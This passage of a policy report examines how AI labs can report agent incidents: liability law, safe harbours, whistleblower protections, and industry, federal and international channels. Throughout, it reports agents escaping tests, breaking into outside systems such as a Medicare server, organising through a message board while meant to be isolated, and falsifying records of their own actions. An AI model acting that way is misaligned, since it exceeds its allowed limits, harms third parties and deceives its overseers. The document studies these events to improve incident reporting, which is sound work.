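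The act works well for a company that has suffered an attack, such as a lab whose model was stolen, but does much less for a lab whose agent carried out the attack. That lab might have a defence against prosecution, since the main federal hacking offences generally require intent and nobody told the agent to break in. But a lawyer advising the lab on whether to report would want firmer protection.

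The list of permitted uses is also valuable because a lab may worry that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, will use a flaw the lab reports to attack someone. The act limits agencies mainly to protecting computer systems, responding to specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Breaking into an adversary's computers is not on the list, although an agency could try to stretch the words "specific threat".

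Whether the act covers a warning about AI depends on what the warning is about. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI, so some of the answers below are uncertain.

| Warning | Is it a cyber threat indicator? |
|---|---|
| Agents escaped a test through an unknown software flaw | Yes, the definition includes security vulnerabilities |
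| An agent found a new way around a website's login | Yes, it includes methods of defeating a security control |
| A model tends to falsify records of its own actions | Doubtful, unless the lab can connect this to an attack |
| A model gives untrained people useful help with a pathogen | No |

Protection also depends on who receives the report. The act bars lawsuits over reports to the federal government only if they go through the DHS system, with a few exceptions, such as when a company tells its own regulator about a threat. The act does not cover reports to foreign governments, so it would not have protected OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

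Even for ordinary hacking, legal protection has not produced a steady flow of reports. The law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* reports that sharing with DHS has fallen to an all-time low. It lists several possible reasons: companies still worry about liability, the act covers a narrow range of information, agencies share little useful information in return, and much of the shared information has little value. Wiley advises companies that would benefit from wider protection, so its emphasis on liability is unsurprising. Wider protection would not fix the other problems, because a company that gets nothing useful back has little reason to report even when it is safe to do so.

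The act has also become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025, and on 12 November Congress revived it until the end of January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* It then lapsed for a few days before Congress renewed it in February 2026 until 30 September, and later extended it to 11 December. On 8 December, House members introduced a spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the act, Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*.

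The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) traces the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul. He wants any long renewal to restrict the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. If the act expires, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected. But a lab deciding whether to build a reporting system around the act cannot know if the act will still apply in a year.

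### Warnings between competitors

Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce can break antitrust law even if they do it for safety. Telling a rival about a dangerous flaw is not such an agreement, but a company's lawyers may fear that the conversation will turn to delaying a product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one.

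For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most of those who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance explains what regulators intend to do, but it does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the customers who brought the September suit. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidance that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems if companies did it properly. Congress still wrote an exemption into the 2015 act.

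For warnings about security flaws, labs therefore already have much of what Amodei requested, as long as the act remains in force. The experts have good reason to oppose a broad exemption, because labs could use it to hide an agreement about prices or release dates. Congress could instead add AI incidents and dangerous-capability findings to the information that companies may exchange under the act, without also deciding whether labs may agree to slow down.

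### The White House's offer of twelve months

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on the threat of liability to make AI companies behave safely. The administration's AI task force had just demanded immediate disclosure from labs. At a meeting on 12 November, the task force took a softer approach. It urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report security flaws and incidents in good faith, according to a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

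The recommendation had no legal force. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), Reuters described a discussion of possible approaches, not a rule or a new protection. On 7 December, the White House followed the recommendation with a memo telling agencies to review their policies immediately and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026).

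Agencies now have 12 months to encourage such reports, including reports of incidents that companies are not legally required to disclose. They are also expected to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). A company that reports a flaw must still fix it. But until an agency changes its own policy, a lab that reports to it has only a general expectation of leniency.

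Accounts differ on whom the task force had in mind. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an unnamed official who said the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. The think tank's newsletter mentions companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and Reuters named banks, energy companies and emergency services. The difference matters for labs because agencies could reasonably grant leniency to a bank that reports an attack its weak defences failed to stop, but refuse it to the lab whose agent carried out the attack.

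The offer also has limits that no federal agency can remove by changing its policy:

- State law. California could still sue a lab or fine it under SB 53.
- Private suits. Hugging Face or its users could still claim damages.
- Reports that a law already requires. These are not voluntary, so the offer covers less as more states pass reporting laws.
- Findings outside cybersecurity, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

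The 12 months could also end before a lab discovers an incident that happened during them. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. If an agent broke into a server in June 2027 and the lab took as long to notice, it would find out in January 2028, after the 12 months had ended.

The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the 2015 act. The memo would be a poor substitute for the act because an agency can decide not to punish a company, but it cannot order a court to dismiss somebody else's lawsuit or exempt competitors from antitrust law. Companies would again depend on officials' discretion, which they found inadequate before 2015.

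### Buying forgiveness by confessing

The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that companies could be careless and then escape the consequences by reporting the incident. If a report cancels the fine, a lab may decide to rely on reporting instead of paying for good safeguards.

An example shows when this is a real danger. Suppose a lab can spend 6 on precautions that reduce the chance of an incident from 50 to 10 percent. If the lab has an incident and does not report it, there is a 20 percent chance that it will be discovered anyway. The example assumes that the fine is the only harm to the lab from reporting.

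| Rule | What the lab does after an incident | Its average fine per incident | What the precautions save it | Does it take them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 20, whether or not it reports | Stays silent | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | No |
| No fine if it reports, 20 if it hides the incident | Reports | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fine of 16 if it reports, 90 if it hides the incident | Reports, since silence would cost 0.2 × 90 = 18 | 16 | 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 | Yes |

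The objection is right about complete forgiveness, which gets labs to report but leaves them no reason to be careful. Having no safe harbour does little better, because a lab that can usually hide its incidents doesn't fear the fine much. Labs will both report and take precautions only if reporting modestly reduces the fine and concealment carries a heavy penalty.

In practice, a lab that reports also loses customers and damages its reputation, so the discount would have to be larger than in the example. Piloting a safe harbour for early, candid reports, as GovAI suggests, could help regulators find the right discount.

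Lawmakers can also protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. Congress did this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires some companies to report cyberattacks on them. Nobody may use such a report, or drafts written only to prepare it, as evidence in court or before a regulator. The company's other records remain available to anyone with a legal right to demand them.

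This distinction would work quite well for AI labs. The most useful part of a report is often the lab's frank opinion of what it did wrong, which is also the part its lawyers will most want to remove. A rule could keep that opinion out of court but let a regulator or a victim obtain the agents' logs. Labs would not be fully protected, because a report may alert a regulator to logs it would never have thought to request. But if the law also barred the regulator from using anything it found that way, a lab could shield itself over almost any incident by reporting it first, since outsiders usually have no other evidence.

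A safe harbour should exclude reckless conduct, but this is hard to write into law. California called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", and a prosecutor could describe many incidents that way afterwards. A lab cannot rely on the protection if it cannot predict whether officials will call it reckless. The exclusion should therefore depend on facts that people can check. For example, a lab might lose protection if it ran hacking tests without confirming that the internet connection was closed, after another lab had published a warning about that mistake, as Anthropic did on 30 July 2026.

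Late reporters should lose protection too. A law could give a lab the full discount for telling the affected party and the authorities within three days of finding an incident, half within 15 days, and none after that. Three days after finding the incidents, Anthropic sent notices to the organisations its models had entered. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, so it would have received no discount. Unlike a single deadline, a sliding scale also gives a lab that has missed the first deadline a reason to report soon.

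The Justice Department rewards companies that confess early to fixing prices together. Only the first company to report the cartel can escape criminal charges, so each has a reason to confess before the others. Since 2022, that company has also had to report promptly after discovering the offence. If the "first only" rule were copied for AI and several labs shared one fault, as Irregular's clients did, a lab that wanted to be first might delay warning the others. It would be better to offer the same reduction in penalties to every lab that reports within the time limit.

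None of these discounts should reduce what a lab owes its victims. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, and a government that forgives a fine has no good reason to also cancel a debt owed to someone else. Companies that confess to price-fixing must likewise make amends to their victims if they want to avoid charges. The risk of lawsuits will still deter some reports, but victims who could not sue would have to cover the losses from the lab's mistakes themselves.

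### Employees who report

A safe harbour for companies does little for an engineer whose employer has decided to stay silent. Protecting that engineer can also change the employer's decision. In the running example, the lab reports only if the chance of exposure rises from 20 to above 45 percent. If four employees know about the incident and each has an independent 10 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance of exposure rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.9⁴), or about 48 percent. The lab then does better to report itself, even if none of the four would have spoken.

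Labs have used contracts to keep staff quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after the story appeared.

California's SB 53 forbids labs from making contracts or policies that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that the lab has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

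An employee who claims retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the person who reported a monthly update, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. These requirements should help with the reluctance to pass bad news upwards.

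But SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices an open internet connection may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected legal violations. SB 53's protection also doesn't cover someone at an outside evaluator such as Irregular, who doesn't work for the lab.

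SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophe also limits its protection for people who report. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to report the Medicare break-in to the attorney general in August 2026. The break-in had injured nobody, and the law probably did not require OpenAI to report it. To be protected, the engineer would have needed a reasonable belief that the break-in pointed to a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Emailing Services Australia directly would have been riskier still, because SB 53 does not protect warnings to victims or foreign governments.

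The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of danger. It would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, throughout the United States. They could report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. People who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, and could win back their jobs and twice the pay they lost. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

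The bill's wording would fit dangerous-capability findings better than SB 53's does. An employee who knew that a model could help with a biological weapon, and that managers had ignored the result, could report this without proving that a catastrophe was likely. The employee would still need somewhere safe to send the report, because a test result that describes how to get such help would be dangerous if it leaked, and a labour investigator or a congressional office may not be equipped to store it securely. The bill would work better if it named a recipient, such as a technical team at CAISI with secure storage, and told employees to send only a description of the danger at first.

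## Channels between companies and between countries

Legal protection makes it safer to send a warning, but someone still has to receive it and pass it to the people who can use it. In 2026, labs could warn each other privately through an industry body, and the US government opened a voluntary channel for reports about AI agents. A large group of technology companies proposed a wider exchange, and Singapore proposed one between countries.

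### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share certain information about AI risks. They include all four labs whose agents later broke into other organisations' systems. Sharing is voluntary and stays within the member companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

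- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, that weaken a model's safety or security.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

An agent that breaks into a stranger's server does not fit this list well, because the listed threats are attacks on models rather than by them. A lab could share the software flaw that let the agent out, or the fact that the model was capable of the attack, but the agreement has no category for incidents themselves.

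Before the agreement, the Forum had tried out briefings on work that its members were publishing, including Anthropic's on jailbreaks and OpenAI's on people who misuse its models. A lab loses little by telling competitors about work it is publishing anyway. The agreement is a harder test of whether labs will share information, because it also covers what they would rather keep to themselves.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. According to the update, they had used it to make their models safer and to develop guidance and test data for questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or someone building a weapon. The update describes no individual case and does not give the number of warnings, who sent them, how quickly they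 arrived or what any recipient changed as a result.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every member contributes or one or two supply nearly all the warnings, as the free-riding models would predict. The Forum could, without helping attackers, publish the number of warnings in each category, how many companies sent at least one, and the typical time between a finding and a warning.

The 2026 break-ins partly tested the agreement. Anthropic says it searched its records because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so any earlier private warning did not prompt the search. This is weak evidence against the Forum's channel, because OpenAI had known about the attack for only a short time and a private warning might have saved only days.

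The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies that are not members and to build other channels that include governments. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's summary of this work, lists a May 2026 policy paper as the latest development and does not mention that either plan has started. Until a channel that includes governments opens, a lab can warn its competitors of a dangerous capability through the Forum without any government hearing about it.

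### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a much broader system. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among those who wrote it. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other organisations could reuse.

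According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report any incident in which an AI system does one of three things:

- enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised

An engineer can check these facts quickly, unlike the questions about deception in California's law. The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing a target was simulated does not excuse a failure to report. It would therefore have covered Anthropic's first three incidents, in which the company had told its models that they were in a simulation.

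The table combines the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report. The last column applies them to the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, as if OpenAI had been a member.

| Step | Time limit | Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | Probably not applicable |
| Tell other affected organisations | As soon as possible | No fixed date |
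| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 18 August |
| Publish a preliminary report | 30 days, with exceptions | 11 September |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 10 November |

The deadline for warning Services Australia, which most needed to know, would have been the vaguest. OpenAI could have argued that 10 September was as soon as possible, given the number of records it had to search. SAFE would have known more than three weeks earlier, so it should be responsible for checking that the victim knows too.

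The 30-day publication limit is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Some exception is reasonable, because an announcement can expose a server that nobody has repaired. But almost every company that has just had an incident is investigating it and talking to lawyers, and OpenAI gave its investigation as the reason for its delay. The exception would be narrower if a company had to tell SAFE which constraint applied and when it expected to publish.

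Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and any passwords it used. Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. He said SAFE follows NASA's reporting system. But NASA relies mostly on people's own accounts and does not protect reports of accidents. SAFE would ask companies for detailed records of their worst incidents, which is much more than NASA asks of a pilot. Hackers would also value a collection of such records, so it would be safer for each company to keep its own and for SAFE to request what it needs.

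SAFE has no safe harbour. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway because the cybersecurity industry is used to exchanging information about attacks. Another Nvidia vice-president, Julien Soriano, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence, because no company had been required to report anything yet. Some of the companies that wrote the draft also stand to gain from others' reports, because agents might attack them or because they sell protection against attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had the most to report, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft.

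As far as is known, SAFE is still a draft open for comments, with no launch date and no way to submit a report.

### The US government's voluntary channels

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing tests of AI models. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

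The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The actions do not have to affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The table applies these definitions to examples.

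| Event | Probable category |
|---|---|
| Agents that a lab meant to isolate set up a message board | Control incident, even if they attack nobody |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Control incident, if the payment is significant |
| Staff leave a test machine online but no agent uses the connection | Control near miss |
| Hidden text on a website tells an agent to steal a password, and it does | Not a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction |
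| An agent told to hack a fictional company hacks a real one of the same name | Unclear |

The last example resembles what happened in Irregular's tests. A lab could say that the agent did as its operator instructed, or that it ignored an implicit rule against attacking real companies. SAFE's draft avoids this argument because its only criteria are whether the system belonged to someone else and whether the agent had permission.

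Four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Lab staff who read only that announcement could conclude that agents breaking internal rules don't count. The full guidance should settle the question, but the government will get inconsistent reports if companies use different versions of the definition.

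In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) writes that labs can report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Hoefer argues that a collection of near misses, unlike a single accident, can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. The guidance also recommends that labs set up a channel for incoming reports, which would help a server owner who finds an agent in the logs and wants to warn the company that runs the agent.

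Several things could prevent the channel from working well. The agencies have different jobs, and somebody has to combine what each receives. In November, NIST still listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities as future work. Labs may also hesitate to tell the NSA about software flaws, given its record with EternalBlue. The White House task force has asked a defence official to design another reporting process, so labs may soon have to work out which reports to send to which federal office.

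Labs can report only the incidents they notice. CyberScoop reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that labs had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people cannot read so much data. The federal guidance warns against depending on AI monitors alone.

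In July 2026, the government also set up a coordination group for software flaws, apparently the same programme as Gold Eagle. AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy companies, use it to share the flaws they find and avoid duplicating repairs. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that developers of open-source models take part, though the White House did not name them.

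After the Hugging Face attack, the group could have helped warn other users of the software whose flaw let OpenAI's agents escape. Other labs also needed to know that agents had organised an attack through a message board, but that is not a software flaw, so it falls outside the group's stated purpose.

### Collections built from press reports

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has been open to the public since 2020. People submit news articles and other published accounts of harm, and editors group those that describe the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to find stories about incidents and hazards in the world's news.

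Both collections depend mainly on stories that have already been published. The Medicare break-in could not have appeared in either until 24 September, 97 days after it happened. The Gemini hacks became public only because the Wall Street Journal found out about them. Dangerous-capability findings rarely appear in either collection, because there is no event for a reporter to describe.

Even a published incident can go unnoticed. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores recounts how a cloud firewall caught an agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training. The team first took it for an ordinary security incident and traced it to their own agent only by comparing the firewall's records with the training records. Alibaba's researchers mentioned this in a long technical paper, but according to Flores, the media did not report it for months.

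Counts from such collections are therefore poor evidence of whether AI is becoming safer. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. The rise could have come from more incidents, more journalists covering AI or more people submitting articles. If the true number of incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 in a year while the share that reached the press rose from 10 to 20 percent, the database would show an increase from 100 to 160.

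The collections are better at showing that a kind of failure exists and how it happened. They cover products in public use, such as a chatbot that gives harmful advice, much better than private tests. A regulator can use them to check a lab's reports. If newspapers have found three incidents and the lab has reported none, the lab should be able to explain why.

They would be more useful if confidential channels recorded incidents in the same way. In 2025, the OECD published a common framework listing 29 items a report might contain. If SAFE and the federal agencies used the same items, researchers could compare de-identified totals from private reports with what the press had found.

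### Who should hold the reports

The table compares the main channels for companies.

| Channel | Who runs it | Who can contribute | What goes in | How fast | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The member companies | Members | Weaknesses, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | No binding deadline | Members |
| SAFE (draft) | A body that no single company controls | Labs, users, cloud providers, researchers and others that join | Incidents and some near misses | Four business days | SAFE and affected parties, then possibly the public |
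| Federal guidance | NIST, NSA and CISA | Mainly organisations that train or test agents | Control incidents and near misses | No binding deadline | The agencies |
| July coordination group | The US government | AI developers and essential services | Software flaws | Not stated | Participants |
| Public collections | A non-profit project and the OECD | Anyone who publishes or submits an account | Published incidents | After publication | Everyone |

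Members of an industry club such as the Forum can quickly exchange technical details with people who understand them. But they also share an interest in keeping embarrassing information from the public, and a small lab or a victim outside the club never hears the warning. A regulator can demand reports and punish companies that hide incidents, but it will probably get little that it cannot compel, as the FAA learned in 1975 when it ran its own reporting scheme. A neutral public body, like NASA in aviation, has a better chance of receiving reports of near misses and frank explanations, though it cannot require anyone to send them.

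Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, argues for a public body in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once filed a report with NASA after another radio call blocked part of an instruction and he flew into restricted airspace. He thinks aviation is a good model for SAFE, but objects that the draft has no equivalent of NASA and includes no international public institution. Participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers".

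Accascina worries that the founding companies will decide during a pilot what counts as an incident, before countries far from the main AI markets can join. He compares this to the management of internet names and addresses, which the US government began handing to a private organisation in 1998. That organisation's international standing was not settled until 2016. He wants public institutions to help define the categories, design the tests and distribute the lessons, but he does not want governments to have a veto or to read confidential reports.

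He also wants lessons to be public by default, with narrow, documented and temporary exceptions, and he would not let the company concerned decide alone whether publication is safe. The draft allows more secrecy. If only members receive the lessons, developers elsewhere will keep repeating mistakes that members already understand, and those developers' agents may attack members' systems.

Flores replied that pilots report to NASA because they get limited immunity, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer the same to AI companies after the summer's break-ins. He added that controllers and radar operators can see what an aircraft does even if the pilot doesn't report it, while the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. He asked what SAFE could offer instead to get companies to report.

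Accascina called this a very good point and answered that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". That would help companies already willing to report, because they would know where to send a warning and what to put in it. It would not give unwilling companies a reason to join, but some of SAFE's backers do business with the labs and could ask them to join when negotiating contracts.

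The objection applies to a public body too, so changing who holds the reports will not be enough. It would probably be sensible to divide the reports. A regulator would receive the serious incidents that the law requires labs to report, and a neutral public body would receive near misses and voluntary explanations. The public body would also get de-identified copies of the regulator's reports, so that it could compare all of them. Companies could keep using the Forum for urgent technical warnings, provided that these did not count as reports to the government.

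### Reports that have to cross a border

An American lab's agent can break into a server in Australia, but under most reporting laws the report goes only to an authority in the lab's own country. California may share incident reports only with a list of bodies that includes no foreign governments. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in to California within days, the state would have had no clear way to pass the report to the Australian government.

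Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission and EU governments to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Labs are more likely to be frank with the AI Office if they know it can't share their secrets with just anyone. But negotiating an agreement can take months, so talks started after a break-in would finish too late. The AI Office could also write warnings that contain nothing confidential, for example by giving the address of a vulnerable page and asking the recipient to check it.

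Government testing institutes have had an international network since November 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore. They have run tests together, so their staff have contacts at other institutes. Members do not have to pass on incident reports, and Australia learned of its break-in from OpenAI's email, not through the network.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing AI incident reports between countries at an online leaders' meeting on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each. They would then look for secure ways to exchange reports, test the process and decide whether a larger system was workable. The pilot would cover serious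 failures and near misses, including those that no law requires anyone to report.

Wong wants reports from governments, businesses and others that use AI, because most current information about the safety of advanced models comes from the companies that build them. Including these users is the proposal's most useful feature, because a lab has more reason to report an incident if its customers in several countries might report it first. Governments likewise report outbreaks more readily when WHO can learn of them from other sources. A business that is one of thousands of users can also stay anonymous more easily than a lab can.

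However, most of the 2026 break-ins happened during labs' own training and tests, where users would not have seen them. The pilot would therefore need to accept reports from victims such as Services Australia, whether or not they used the lab's products.

No country is yet known to have accepted the proposal. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said interested countries would continue talks between experts, but gave no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead.

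On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call therefore lacks the government with the most power over American labs. It also sets no deadlines, so a company could send an alert two months after an incident without breaking its promise.

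### What rival governments might tell each other

Governments that distrust each other have sometimes agreed to exchange warnings. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, countries including the Soviet Union adopted a convention that requires governments to warn others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border. The convention lets governments choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

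AI incidents give rivals a similar reason to talk, because a country can mistake a rival's escaped agent for a spy. Suppose an agent from one country gets into another's defence network, and admitting this would do its government 20 units of harm through embarrassment. If the government stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the other side finds the agent, takes it for a deliberate attack and retaliates, doing 500 units of harm. Silence therefore does 50 units of harm on average, so the government does better to give the warning. Such a misunderstanding is realistic, since Australia's procedures assumed that an intruder was malicious even when its officials were dealing with a company from a friendly country.

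The calculation is different for a dangerous-capability finding. Suppose a government's testers discover that a new model can break into most power companies. If the government told a rival, the rival could protect its own grid, slightly reducing the chance of a disaster that hurt both countries. That might be worth 10 to the government. But it would also show the rival's military what to build, a harm of 40. The rival can't discover the test result for itself, so the government gives up only the benefit of 10 by keeping quiet.

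Some of this conflict disappears if the danger comes from a third party. Neither government wants terrorists to make a pathogen with an AI model's help, and a warning that this has become possible gives away less of a military advantage than a warning about a new hacking method does. But the sender would still reveal how advanced its models were and how well it could test them. The rival might also suspect that the warning was a trick to slow its research. Governments are therefore likely to share such findings first with allies, and with rivals only when the danger is imminent.

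A government can also recommend a precaution without explaining the finding behind it. In 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, publicly described the electronic locks the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. He did not have to reveal how to defeat the locks or how powerful the weapons were. A government whose testers found a model unusually good at attacking one type of industrial controller could likewise advise other countries to disconnect those controllers from the internet, though experts in those countries might guess why.
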